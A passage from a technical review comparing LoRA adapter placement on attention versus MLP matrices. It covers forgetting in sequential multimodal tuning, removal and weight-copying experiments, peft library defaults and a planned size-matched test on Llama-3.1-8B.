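The main model was LLaVA-OneVision, in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors and an ordinary language model reads these together with the text. It learned five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. The training data totalled about 108,000 examples, and training never returned to the data for an earlier skill. Eight other benchmarks, covering areas such as diagrams, charts, documents and science questions, measured what the model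 forgot.

The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over three orders of the skills. Before training, the model averaged 43.9% on the five skills and 76.4% on the eight other benchmarks.

| Trained weights | Gain on each skill just after training | Later change on skills already trained | Net gain on all five at the end | Change on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, k, v | +14.9 | −0.5 | +14.5 | +0.2 |
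| q, k, v, o | +24.9 | −2.3 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
| gate, up | +30.5 | −4.2 | +27.1 | −2.1 |
| gate, up, down | +31.1 | −19.5 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.5 | +13.0 | −23.3 |

Just after training on each skill, attention was 6.2 points behind the full MLP, having learned 80% as much. That difference seems too small to explain the gap in forgetting. Suppose the MLP's changes were scaled down to 80%, and that learning fell in proportion to the scale and forgetting in proportion to its square, as in the second term of Lu and colleagues' limit. The model would still lose about 10 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 0.6 for attention. Real models may not follow that rule, but it would have to be badly wrong for the difference in learning to explain the gap.

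By the end of the sequence, the attention-trained model was also ahead on the new skills. It kept most of what it had learned, while the MLP-trained model lost much of each skill when it trained on the next. Attention was better on both measures for someone planning several rounds of tuning.

Training the gate and up matrices while freezing the down matrix reduced learning by only 0.6 points and cut the loss on other benchmarks from 15.7 points to 2.1, a clear improvement in the tradeoff. Compared with training attention, it led to 5.6 points more learning and 1.5 points more forgetting, so the choice between those two depends on how much a user values the model's old abilities.

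Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, using only one order of the skills:

| Trained weights | LLaVA-NeXT: gain | LLaVA-NeXT: other benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL: gain | Qwen2.5-VL: other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, k, v, o | +28.3 | −7.7 | +16.1 | +0.6 |
| gate, up | +28.0 | −8.7 | +16.8 | −4.6 |
| gate, up, down | +34.9 | −16.3 | +17.7 | −10.9 |
| Whole language model | +36.2 | −35.9 | +16.8 | −24.6 |

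The Qwen2.5-VL results are the best evidence that training attention can give a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting, not just a smaller change. The model learned about the same amount with all four placements, within 1.6 points, but the effects on other benchmarks ranged from a slight improvement to a loss of nearly 25 points. It already did well on the five skills, averaging 52.1% before training, so training the MLP had less to add. This fits the earlier pattern that attention-only placement does well on tasks that need only a modest change.

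Tuning attention caused more forgetting in LLaVA-NeXT than in the other two models. It led to as much learning as tuning the gate and up matrices and one point less forgetting, but that difference is too small to mean much with only one order of skills. Tuning the full MLP led to 6.6 points more learning than tuning attention and 8.6 points more loss elsewhere. By the end of the sequence, it also had the higher net gain on the new skills, 26.6 points against 21.9.

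The number of trained weights doesn't explain this pattern well. LLaVA-NeXT uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model, so the attention matrices have about 1.3 billion weights, the gate and up matrices 3.8 billion, and the whole MLP 5.6 billion. Training the gate and up matrices changed nearly three times as many weights as training attention, but led to almost the same learning and forgetting.

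It's uncertain how far this applies to LoRA. Zhu and colleagues tested LoRA only on the MLP, where it often learned less than the other methods, and they didn't try it on the gate and up matrices alone. A low-rank adapter already restricts the update, so freezing the down matrix may help much less than it did when every weight in that matrix could change. However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman's safety tuning did use LoRA, and it also favoured the up matrix over the down matrix.

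### Forgetting as a habit of answering

Zhu and colleagues also investigated why MLP training did so much damage. They suspected that the model had picked up a habit from the new task rather than lost its older abilities. For example, a model trained to count objects may keep answering with numbers when someone asks for a description.

They measured this with captions for ordinary images. At each position in a caption that the model was writing, they found the number word or digit to which it gave the highest probability, then averaged these probabilities:

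$$\text{number bias} = \text{average of } \max_{v \in C}\, p(v \mid \text{image and caption so far}),$$

where $C$ is a fixed set of digits and number words. During training on the counting task, the bias rose steeply when they trained the MLP or the whole language model. It stayed near its original level when they trained attention, although that model learned to count as well. Across methods and stages of training, a higher bias went with more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

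The captions show the same pattern. After 1,000 training steps on counting, the attention-trained model still described images in detail, while the MLP-trained model wrote sentences such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". Apparently, the MLP-trained model could still recognize what was in the picture but had started answering every request as if it were a counting question.

A correlation alone would be weak evidence, because both the bias and the forgetting grow as training continues. Two other results make the explanation more convincing. First, some of the abilities the model lost after training on counting came back when it trained on the next skill, even though the new data was unrelated to them. That would be unlikely if training had erased the knowledge. Second, the researchers trained the MLP using Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes to the model's output probabilities.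 The number bias then changed little, and the model kept most of its performance on the other benchmarks.

Their explanation for why the MLP causes this habit is less secure. They regard attention as mainly routing information and the down matrix as writing features that directly affect the next word, which is why they tried freezing it. But attention's output matrix also writes to the residual stream. In LLaVA-OneVision, training it along with q, k and v improved learning by 10 points and lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 0.8. Adding the down matrix to gate and up improved learning by 0.6 points and lowered the other scores by 13.6. Writing to the residual stream is evidently not enough to cause severe forgetting, so something more specific to the down matrix must be involved.

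DomLoRA's single adapter on a down matrix preserved older abilities better than all-linear LoRA. A small change to one down matrix may be harmless even if large changes to all of them cause forgetting.

If much forgetting is a learned habit of answering in a particular way, it should be worst when the training data have one narrow format. Instruction mixes with many kinds of request would then cause less forgetting, which fits the mild forgetting that Biderman and colleagues saw on Tülu-v2. The MLP's disadvantage might therefore be much smaller for a general assistant than it was for counting or reading clocks. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing attention and MLP adapters that learned a broad mix equally well.

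### Restricting the update instead of the placement

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, reduced forgetting while keeping the MLP as a LoRA target. They took two small Qwen2.5 models trained in mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned each model separately on eight common-sense tasks and on a software tool-use task.

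With ordinary LoRA, how much the model forgot depended heavily on the training data. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.8% on mathematics problems before fine-tuning. Its score fell to an average of 8.3% after training on one of the common-sense tasks, but only to 58.2% after training on the tool-use task.

Some of this forgetting looks like a change in how the model answers. After one of these runs, the model's score fell from 84.2% to zero on GSM8K, which calls for written solutions, but only from 65.9% to 42.0% on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions from MMLU. A model that had learned to give short answers without reasoning would show roughly this pattern, but the drop on multiple choice suggests that this model lost more than its habit of working through problems.

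Null-Basis LoRA prevents an adapter from responding to the kinds of input that occur during mathematical reasoning. It works in three steps:

1. Let the model solve some mathematics problems and record the vectors that enter each matrix. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $H$.
2. Find the main directions in these vectors, which together account for 99% of their squared size. Collect the remaining directions as the columns of a matrix $N$, so that $HN$ is close to zero.
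3. Replace LoRA's $A$ with $CN^{\top}$, keep $N$ fixed, and train $B$ and $C$.

The update is then $\Delta W = BCN^{\top}$. For the recorded vectors, the change in the matrix's output is

$$H\,\Delta W^{\top} = (HN)\,C^{\top}B^{\top} \approx 0,$$

whatever values $B$ and $C$ take. The adapter can still respond to inputs that have a component in the remaining directions. In the 3-billion-parameter model, those made up about 34% of all input directions for q, k and v, 29% for the up matrix and 45% for the down matrix.

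With this restriction, the model averaged 84.6% on the nine new tasks, against 84.7% with ordinary LoRA. Its average on the original mathematics problems was 63.2%, against 13.9%. The restriction therefore reduced forgetting with almost no loss of learning, and this improvement in the tradeoff is far larger than any that a LoRA study has shown for placement.

Fang and colleagues then compared placements within their method. These are averages over the eight common-sense tasks, with each model's score on its original mathematics benchmark alongside:

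| Adapted matrices | 3B: new tasks (%) | 3B: mathematics (%) | 1.5B: new tasks (%) | 1.5B: mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, k, v | 66.3 | 63.4 | 72.9 | 79.5 |
| up, down | 84.8 | 63.3 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| q, k, v, up | 84.9 | 63.5 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| q, k, v, up, down | 85.4 | 63.4 | 81.2 | 79.5 |

Attention adapters learned much less without preserving any more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the multimodal result, because the method itself protects reasoning in every placement, which hides any differences in natural forgetting. The table does show that when something else controls forgetting, restricting adapters to q, k and v has no benefit that makes up for the reduced learning.

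The comparison also makes attention look weaker than it probably is, because it left out the output matrix, which contributed a large part of attention's learning in LLaVA-OneVision. At equal rank, the q, k and v adapters in the 3-billion-parameter model would also have only about a quarter as many parameters as the MLP adapters. The restriction itself seems less likely to have made attention look weaker, because it left q, k and v a slightly larger share of free directions than the up matrix.

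A few scores are odd enough to suggest failed training. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 44.87% with adapters on q, k and v and 93.69% with all five. The same narrow placement scored higher on the harder ARC-Challenge (54.35%), and the smaller model reached 79.76% on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag, the narrow placement was only one point behind. Unsuitable settings, such as a learning rate that worked for only some of the datasets, might produce such an uneven pattern, but a general lack of capacity in attention wouldn't.

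When Fang and colleagues loosened the restriction to protect only the directions that account for 75% of the recorded vectors' squared size, instead of 99%, the smaller model's average on mathematics fell from 79.5% to 58.8%, while its average on the new tasks stayed at about 81%. The looser restriction caused a lot of forgetting and no additional learning, so at least some of the damage from fine-tuning is avoidable even when the adapters cover the MLP.

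Yao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of update. Their method, GAIN, multiplies existing features by trained numbers instead of adding a new matrix. Scaling the inputs to the attention output matrix lowered perplexity on new domains by 10.8% and left earlier domains 10.5% better than before any training. Scaling the MLP's hidden units as well improved both learning and retention, to 17.9% and 12.9% respectively. LoRA on the attention output matrix, trained more slowly until it had improved about as much on the new domains (17.6%), left earlier domains 7.2% worse.

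They argue that scaling is safe because it keeps a matrix's outputs within the space spanned by its original columns, while LoRA can add new directions. This can't fully explain the difference, because pretrained matrices usually have full rank. The columns of a full-rank attention output matrix or down matrix already span every possible output, so LoRA has no new directions to add. Their measurements are more persuasive than the proof. After training on all eight domains, the ten strongest directions of the LoRA-adapted matrices overlapped with the original ones by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 when scaling was applied to both attention and the MLP.

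## Do placement results show where tuning changes are stored?

Biderman and colleagues found that MLP adapters produced most of the gain on code, and took this as potential evidence that MLP blocks are "the primary loci for continual learning in LoRA". *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* similarly suggests, based on experiments with documents, that adapters store facts mainly in the MLP. Both groups inferred where the change is stored from where an adapter works best.

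"Where is the change?" can mean three different things, and each needs its own experiment:

- Sufficiency: can training these modules alone produce the behaviour? To find out, put adapters only on them and freeze everything else.
- Necessity: if adapters on all modules train together, does the behaviour survive without these ones? To find out, switch them off and test the model again.
- Full fine-tuning: where does training put the change when every weight can move? To find out, compare the weights before and after, or copy some of the tuned weights into the original model.

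Placement comparisons test only sufficiency, so even a high score for MLP-only adapters leaves the other two questions open.

### An invented example

Suppose a model answers in French whenever a score $y$ reaches 8, and training pushes $y$ towards 10. Two adapters with one weight each contribute to the score:

$$y = a + 3m.$$

The attention adapter's weight is $a$, the MLP adapter's is $m$, and both start at zero. Either adapter alone can produce French, with $a = 10$ or $m = 10/3$.

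When the two adapters are trained together by plain gradient descent, the gradient for $m$ is always three times as large as the gradient for $a$, because a change in $m$ moves $y$ three times as far. Training ends at $a = 1$ and $m = 3$, with the MLP adapter supplying 9 of the 10 points. The model still answers in French if the attention adapter is removed, which leaves $y$ at 9, but not if the MLP adapter is removed, which leaves $y$ at 1. This removal test would suggest that the behaviour is stored in the MLP, although the attention adapter could have produced it alone.

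The outcome also depends on the optimizer. If it moved both weights by equal steps, as Adam roughly does early in training, both would end at 2.5. Their contributions would be 2.5 and 7.5, and removing either adapter would stop the French output. Full fine-tuning could give another result, because it can change weights that neither adapter covers.

In the same example, MLP-only placement could score higher than attention-only placement if both runs stop early. With plain gradient descent at a shared learning rate, it initially raises $y$ nine times as fast, because its gradient is three times as large and the same parameter change moves $y$ three times as far. When training stops, $y$ may have reached 8 only in the MLP-only run.

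### Removing adapters from a reasoning model

To test necessity, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, on all seven types of matrix in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained for five epochs on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 problems with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model but recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks.

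The model's 64 layers had 256 adapters on attention matrices and 192 on MLP matrices. Ward and colleagues switched them off one at a time and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities changed. MLP adapters had a much larger effect than attention adapters, and those on gate matrices had the largest on average. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most.

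A change in output probabilities may or may not make the answers worse. So Ward and colleagues also removed all the adapters of one kind at once and reran the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before tuning (%) | All adapters (%) | Attention adapters removed (%) | MLP adapters removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 84.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |

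The clearest result is on MATH-500, where tuning raised the score by 7.6 points. Removing the attention adapters lowered it by 1.0 point, and removing the MLP adapters lowered it by 6.6. AIME shows the same pattern, with 11 correct answers after removing the attention adapters and 4 after removing the MLP adapters, but it has only 30 problems. On GPQA's 198 science questions, removing either set of adapters erased most of the gain, and the two resulting scores differed by only two questions, so the attention adapters were needed almost as much as the MLP adapters.

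Adapter size is a confound here too. At equal rank, the MLP adapters in this model have about three times as many parameters as the attention adapters, so removing them deletes about three quarters of the trained parameters.

### Adapters that learned to work together

Another problem with removal tests, including those on CLIP, is that each adapter adjusts during training to a model that contains all the others. Without the MLP adapters, the attention adapters in later layers receive inputs unlike those they trained on, and may worsen the model's answers in ways they would not have if trained alone. On AIME, the model with only its attention adapters solved three fewer problems than the untuned model. That difference could be chance, but if the attention adapters had just learned very little, the two scores would have been about the same.

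Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this kind of dependence between early and late layers. The method takes a base model and a tuned version, splits both at the same layer, and runs all four combinations of early and late halves. The same arithmetic works for attention and MLP adapters:

$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{MLP}} - Y_{\text{attention}} + Y_{\text{none}},$$

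where each $Y$ is the score with only the named adapters switched on. If $I$ is positive, the adapters achieve more together than their separate gains add up to, so removing one set also weakens the other. If $I$ is negative, their contributions overlap and each set can partly replace the other.

The rank-1 experiment has all four scores. The interaction is about +23 points on AIME, zero on MATH-500 and +5 on GPQA. The separate contributions therefore add up to the combined gain on MATH-500, but on the other two tests, assigning each set of adapters its own share of the gain would be misleading.

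Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025), in *How Relevance Emerges*, ran the same kind of removal on models that rank search results, and got a different pattern. They trained rank-8 adapters on attention and the MLP together, then zeroed one set. The scores are NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for putting relevant passages near the top:

| Active adapters | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
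|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
| MLP | 0.434 | 0.439 | 0.626 |
| Attention | 0.599 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Both | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.757 |
| Interaction $I$ | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.38 |

The attention adapters did better alone than the MLP adapters in all three models. All three interactions are negative, meaning that the two sets together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. This overlap is largest in Pythia, where either set alone recovers most of the gain. A ceiling on the achievable score could explain some of the overlap, since gains from one set leave less room for gains from the other.

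Nijasure and colleagues also trained MLP adapters alone, and Llama reached 0.750, about 98% of the score with both attention and MLP adapters. After joint training, adapters on the same MLP matrices had scored only 0.434. That low score reflects how joint training divided the task between the adapters, and is weak evidence of what MLP adapters can learn. The table therefore doesn't establish that Llama's ranking ability is mainly in attention. The invented example showed the same problem with the roles of attention and MLP reversed. Nijasure and colleagues don't report training attention adapters alone, which might have worked just as well.

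Zhou's experiments suggest that this division can vary even when the behaviour is identical. In one test, LoRA adapters learned to give the same responses in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed order. One version of the training data requested the format in ordinary words, and the other used a meaningless code. Adapters trained on either version produced the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, but with the codes, the late layers depended much more on the tuned early layers. The interaction between early and late layers was 5.6 logits higher on Qwen3-4B and 4.2 higher on Llama-3.1-8B (a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before softmax).

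A large effect from the late layers doesn't imply that it depends strongly on the tuned early layers either. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers raised the score of the tuned model's preferred token by 3.4 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.3 when they followed OpenMath2's own. Across five instruction-tuned models, the average effect was 0.8 logits after the base model's early layers and 2.4 after the tuned ones. Zhou divided models by depth, not by module type, but a benchmark score that can't show how tuning changes are divided by depth is also unlikely to show how they are divided between attention and feed-forward layers.

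### Keeping and omitting the same adapters

Redundancy is easier to see when an experiment tests each part of a model both by removing it and by keeping it alone. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) ran both kinds of test on attention adapters in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*. They used RankLLaMA-7B, a search-ranking model made by training rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2-7B. In the "omit" test, they removed the attention adapters from only one part of the model. In the "keep" test, they kept the attention adapters in only that part. They left the MLP adapters on in both tests.

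For each of 50 queries, the model had to rank one relevant passage among 99 random ones. Fine-tuning had raised its NDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. Both tests, run on windows of six layers, suggested that the middle of the network mattered most. Omitting the attention adapters in layers 13 to 18 lowered the score most, and keeping only the adapters in a window within layers 10 to 18 left it more than 0.4 above the base model's.

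The two tests disagreed about some later layers. Many heads in layers 25 to 32 were among the most useful when kept alone, but the model did slightly better when the tuning on several heads between layers 19 and 32 was omitted. Perlman and colleagues interpret a region as redundant if keeping it helps but omitting it does little harm, because other parts of the network can do the same work. Neither test alone would reveal such redundancy.

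Perlman and colleagues compare the keep scores with a base model that has no adapters, but every model in the keep tests has MLP adapters. Part of the 0.4 gain must therefore come from the MLP adapters, unless they have no effect on their own. This may be why keeping any single attention layer gave nearly the same improvement, apart from layers 14 and 29. A model with MLP adapters and no attention adapters would have been a better baseline. Differences between windows are still informative, but the experiment can't compare attention with the MLP because it never removes an MLP adapter.

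### Where an effect passes

Another common approach is to change a module's output while the model runs and measure how much the tuned behaviour changes. This shows how much the behaviour depends on that output, but not which of the weight changes made in training are responsible for it.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* shows the difference between where tuning changes weights and where its effects appear, since its adapters were only on q, k and v. A follow-up test ran the adapted model while replacing one block's output at a time with the output from a run without adapters. MLP blocks accounted for 62% to 64% of the measured effect on three datasets, although none of their weights had changed. A comparable measurement on the model without LoRA gave 56% to 60%, so most of the MLP's share seems to reflect how the model normally works.

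Changed MLP weights can also alter attention patterns, because earlier MLPs influence what later layers attend to. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) copied attention patterns, or how much attention goes to each position, between checkpoints of Tulu and OLMo models. Swapping the patterns in a middle band of layers transferred about 60% to 70% of a post-training change in how the models responded to cues in a question. Part of that effect could come from changed MLP weights rather than changed attention weights.

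A module's importance to the model is also a poor guide to where training works best. *Where Should LoRA Go?* cites earlier work in which removing the recurrent part of a hybrid model multiplied perplexity by 35,200, while removing attention multiplied it by 82. Attention was still the better LoRA target.

### Where full fine-tuning puts the change

Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight tensor. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared released base and instruction-tuned models. It found changes in all 291 weight tensors in Llama-3.1-8B and in 337 of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the two exceptions were small bias vectors. Most of these changes were small relative to the weights, and many may have little effect on behaviour. Biderman and colleagues found that updates have higher rank in the MLP, but this also doesn't show which updates matter.

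Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tested this by copying tuned weights into the base model. They studied Llama pairs on instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters. First they found a direction in the residual stream associated with following the instruction. Then they copied the weights of one attention head or one MLP unit and calculated

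$$\text{share restored} = \frac{F(\text{base with copied weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})},$$

where $F$ measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with that direction. To check the parts they had identified, they also removed or restored them in groups and tested whether the model followed the instruction.

Removing a few important attention heads sharply reduced performance, but copying them into the base model recovered little of it, so these heads were necessary but not sufficient. Groups of MLP units were both necessary and sufficient, and MLP weights had also changed more on average than attention weights. These results are the best support for a version of the locus claim that covers full fine-tuning. But Sun and colleagues copied only each head's query and output weights, leaving out any changes training had made to the key or value weights,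 which may have made attention look less sufficient than it was.

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for reasoning. They compared Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had tuned on reasoning. In the 14B and 32B models, the attention output matrix had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences. In a 1.5B model, copying only the tuned output matrices into the base model raised the number of AIME problems it solved from two to six, while the fully tuned model solved seven. Copying the tuned MLPs made the model produce repetitive nonsense.

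The nonsense output doesn't show that the MLP changes were unimportant, because those weights had trained alongside others that Shao and Wu didn't copy. Copying the output matrices helped smaller models, but it brought little improvement from 7B upwards.

Their training experiment is more useful here. It used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model as the rank-1 experiment, and s1K, a closely related set of 1,000 reasoning examples. Shao and Wu trained selected weights directly, without LoRA:

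| Trained weights | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Embeddings and output head | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| The same, with o | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| The same, with q, k, v, o | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Whole model | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

All the partial runs also trained the normalization weights. With every MLP frozen, adding the attention output matrix to the trained weights was enough to match full fine-tuning on AIME and recover about three quarters of the gain on MATH-500, but only a third on GPQA. The embeddings and output head can't explain these gains alone, since training them without the attention matrices made the model worse on two of the three tests.

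On MATH-500, then, removing the MLP adapters destroyed most of the gain in one experiment, and training with frozen MLPs recovered most of it in another. These results are compatible. The rank-1 model had come to rely on its MLP adapters, but a model that trains without them can find another solution. (Changing every weight in the output matrices is far less restrictive than rank 1, so this doesn't show that a small attention adapter would do as well.)

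The same experiment can give different answers for different models. *Represented but misread* (2026) put the base model's early attention or MLP blocks back into tuned models and measured d′, a score for how well a model discriminates between two kinds of case. In OLMo 2, the base's MLP blocks restored discrimination almost completely, and its attention blocks restored it only partly. In Apertus, the attention blocks raised d′ by 0.17, the MLP blocks by 0.18 and both together by 0.59. Because the combined gain in Apertus is larger than the sum of the separate gains, dividing the change between attention and the MLP would be arbitrary.

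### Storage, more directions or easier training?

Even if placement results don't show where the change is stored, there are several possible reasons why MLP adapters often perform better. One is that the behaviour requires changes to the MLP, in which case attention-only adapters should perform worse at any rank and learning rate, however long they train. Shao and Wu's results are evidence against this explanation for competition mathematics, at least when whole matrices can change. The explanation is more plausible for new facts such as telephone numbers, though the existing comparisons there didn't match adapter sizes.

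The size-matched Thinking Machines pair is evidence against the simplest version of another explanation, that MLP adapters win because they offer more trainable directions. If that were the reason, extra rank should let attention catch up. In each block, the attention adapters had 4 × 256 = 1,024 rank-1 pieces and the MLP adapters had 3 × 128 = 384, but the attention adapters still performed worse. However, the MLP adapters had a larger set of frozen weights to modify, and under the kernel argument, extra attention rank can't make up for the gradients missing from the MLP.

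One way to test this would be to adapt the MLP in only 8 evenly spaced layers of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Those adapters would cover about 1.4 billion frozen weights, close to the 1.3 billion in all the attention layers. If the MLP's advantage disappeared at equal adapter size, it would probably have come from the larger number of weights that MLP adapters usually cover. If the advantage persisted, the explanation would have to lie in the MLP's function or gradients.

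Attention adapters may also be able to express the same solution but learn it more slowly in ordinary training. In that case, separate learning-rate sweeps and longer runs would narrow the gap. A better training signal might also narrow it, such as training an attention-only adapter to match the output probabilities of a model with successful MLP adapters. If the attention adapter then performed as well as the MLP adapter, limited capacity couldn't have been the problem.

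Removing adapters can't by itself show whether the tuning changes are stored in those layers or the layers were just easier to train. In the invented example, the MLP's larger gradient made it learn faster and also account for most of the improvement. A more informative experiment would train both sets of adapters, remove the MLP ones, and then continue training the attention adapters. If the score recovered fully, that would mean the MLP adapters had been necessary only to that particular solution. If it levelled off well below its old value even with a tuned learning rate, that would be much stronger evidence that attention couldn't replace what the MLP had learned.

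## How should someone choose and test a placement?

On an ordinary transformer, the best starting point is LoRA on all the linear matrices in the blocks or on the MLP matrices alone. Attention-only LoRA usually did worse in size-matched comparisons. Adapting all the linear matrices is safer for anyone without time to test, because it leaves out no type of layer that the task might need. But several popular tools adapt fewer matrices by default.

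### What the libraries do by default

In version 0.20.0 of Hugging Face's peft library, a user who sets no target modules still gets the 2021 recipe. By default, according to the peft documentation, the library puts adapters on the query and value matrices, with rank 8 and $\alpha$ = 8. It looks up each architecture's matrix names in a table, and a copy of that table on Hugging Face lists "q_proj" and "v_proj" for Llama. On Llama-3.1-8B, the default trains 3.4 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as all-linear placement at the same rank.

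The default also varies between architectures. GPT-NeoX stores its query, key and value weights in one matrix, so the default adapts all three. If the table has no entry for an architecture, peft stops with an error and the user has to name the modules.

Setting the targets to "all-linear" adapts every linear layer except the output matrix. Thinking Machines apparently adapted that matrix too, so the option doesn't quite reproduce its runs. The option can also adapt layers the user didn't mean to include. In a hybrid model it includes the linear projections of the recurrent layers, and in a multimodal model it can include the vision or audio encoder. Oumi, another training library, has an exclusion list for leaving such layers out, and peft has a similar setting.

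Other tools leave the decision to the user. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.components._peft.lora* defaults to an empty list of targets, with the all-linear option off. Its default rank is 8, the same as in peft, but its default $\alpha$ is 32, which makes the multiplier on the adapter's output four times as large.

The guides mostly recommend broader placement than the defaults. Hugging Face's guide to *LoRA Without Regret*, in the documentation for its TRL training library, recommends all-linear adapters, with rank 256 for supervised training and 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. Raschka, in *Where to insert LoRA adapters*, treats query and value as an efficient baseline but notes that the original experiments don't show this pair is best for modern instruction tuning.

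Some published advice is out of date. HackerNoon's *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA’s Effectiveness in Model Training* reprints an early draft by Biderman and colleagues, which recommends adapting all modules at a low rank such as 16. Adapting all modules is still good advice, but the later version of the same study found that rank matters a great deal for code.

### Reasons to start somewhere else

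Attention-only placement is a reasonable first choice for hybrid models, although the evidence for it comes from two small models. Adapting more modules isn't necessarily safer in hybrid models, so it's worth listing the target modules by name and testing each combination.

A strict limit on forgetting is another reason to change the placement, but it makes sense to try stopping training earlier or scaling down the finished adapter first, since both take very little effort. The peft library also has a function that weakens directions in a trained adapter that have little in common with the original weights, although Hugging Face warns that this removes some of what the adapter learned. If these measures aren't enough, the most promising placements are gate and up without down, or all four attention matrices. Both did well in multimodal models whose weights were trained directly, so they still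 need testing with LoRA.

Adapter size matters to a service that stores thousands of adapters, but lowering the rank is a better first step than leaving out the MLP. On Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, an attention-only adapter at rank 16 takes up 27 megabytes, an MLP-only adapter at rank 8 takes up 28, and an all-linear adapter at rank 5 takes up 26. At rank 1, an all-linear adapter takes up about 5 megabytes.

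Speed depends partly on how many matrices have adapters. An adapter that stays separate from the base weights adds two small multiplications for each matrix it covers, so MLP-only placement, with three matrices per block, adds fewer than attention-only with four or all-linear with seven. Switching to an adapter that covers more layers can also cause a delay, because a compiled model may have to recompile. For this reason, *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a guide for Hugging Face's Transformers library, recommends loading the adapter with the most target layers first.

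Leaving out the MLP is easier to justify in mixture-of-experts models. During generation, peft computes the adapter's contribution for every expert, including those the router didn't pick, which can slow the model substantially. To avoid this, Hugging Face recommends merging the adapter into the base weights, but then each adapter needs its own copy of the model. The serving engine vLLM has supported separate adapters on such experts since version 0.11.2, so the choice depends on the software as well as the model.

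### A test on Llama-3.1-8B

Suppose someone wants to teach the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, using 100,000 examples with about 300 response tokens each. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the guide for its Tinker training service, gives a very rough rule that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the data has response tokens. The adapter would then need at least about 30 million parameters, so a budget of 55 million leaves some room.

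The rule isn't a guarantee, since rank 256 did much better on Magicoder than rank 64, which already satisfied it. If the budget might be too small, it's worth repeating the comparison with the ranks doubled.

These ranks give the three placements nearly the same size:

| Placement | Rank | Trainable parameters | $\alpha$ if set to $2r$ | Multiplier if $\alpha$ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only (q, k, v, o) | 64 | 54,525,952 | 128 | 0.50 |
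| MLP-only (gate, up, down) | 31 | 54,853,632 | 62 | 1.03 |
| All-linear | 21 | 55,050,240 | 42 | 1.52 |

The largest adapter is only 1% bigger than the smallest. The last two rows also compare adapting only the MLP with splitting the same parameter budget between the MLP and attention, which the main studies don't do.

**The experimenter should settle the data and tests first.** All three placements should use the same examples, batch size and number of passes. Thinking Machines found that LoRA sometimes lost more performance than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, and that a higher rank didn't help, so Hugging Face's guide suggests an effective batch size below 32. If the data has several answers to the same prompt, they should all go into either the training or the validation set. Otherwise the validation loss partly measures how well the model remembers prompts from training. The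 experimenter should also decide in advance how big a difference would change the choice of placement.

**A comparison should use one rule for $\alpha$ and report it.** The two common rules, $\alpha = 2r$ and $\alpha = 32$, both introduce differences between the three placements. With $\alpha = 2r$, each attention matrix in the attention-only adapter initially moves about three times as fast as in the all-linear adapter, because its rank is three times as high. With $\alpha$ fixed at 32, the early changes should match, but the multipliers $\alpha/r$ differ. A learning-rate sweep can compensate for much of either difference. Repeating each placement's best run under the other rule, with the learning rate adjusted in proportion to the change in $\alpha$, takes three more runs and gives a rough idea of whether the ranking depends on the rule.

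**Each placement needs its own learning-rate sweep.** A good centre is ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fitted a formula to sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models and got a ratio of 9.8. If full fine-tuning works best at 0.00001, the sweep could cover 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001. If the best result is at either end, the sweep needs to extend further in that direction. This is most likely for attention-only adapters, since narrow placements can need higher rates.

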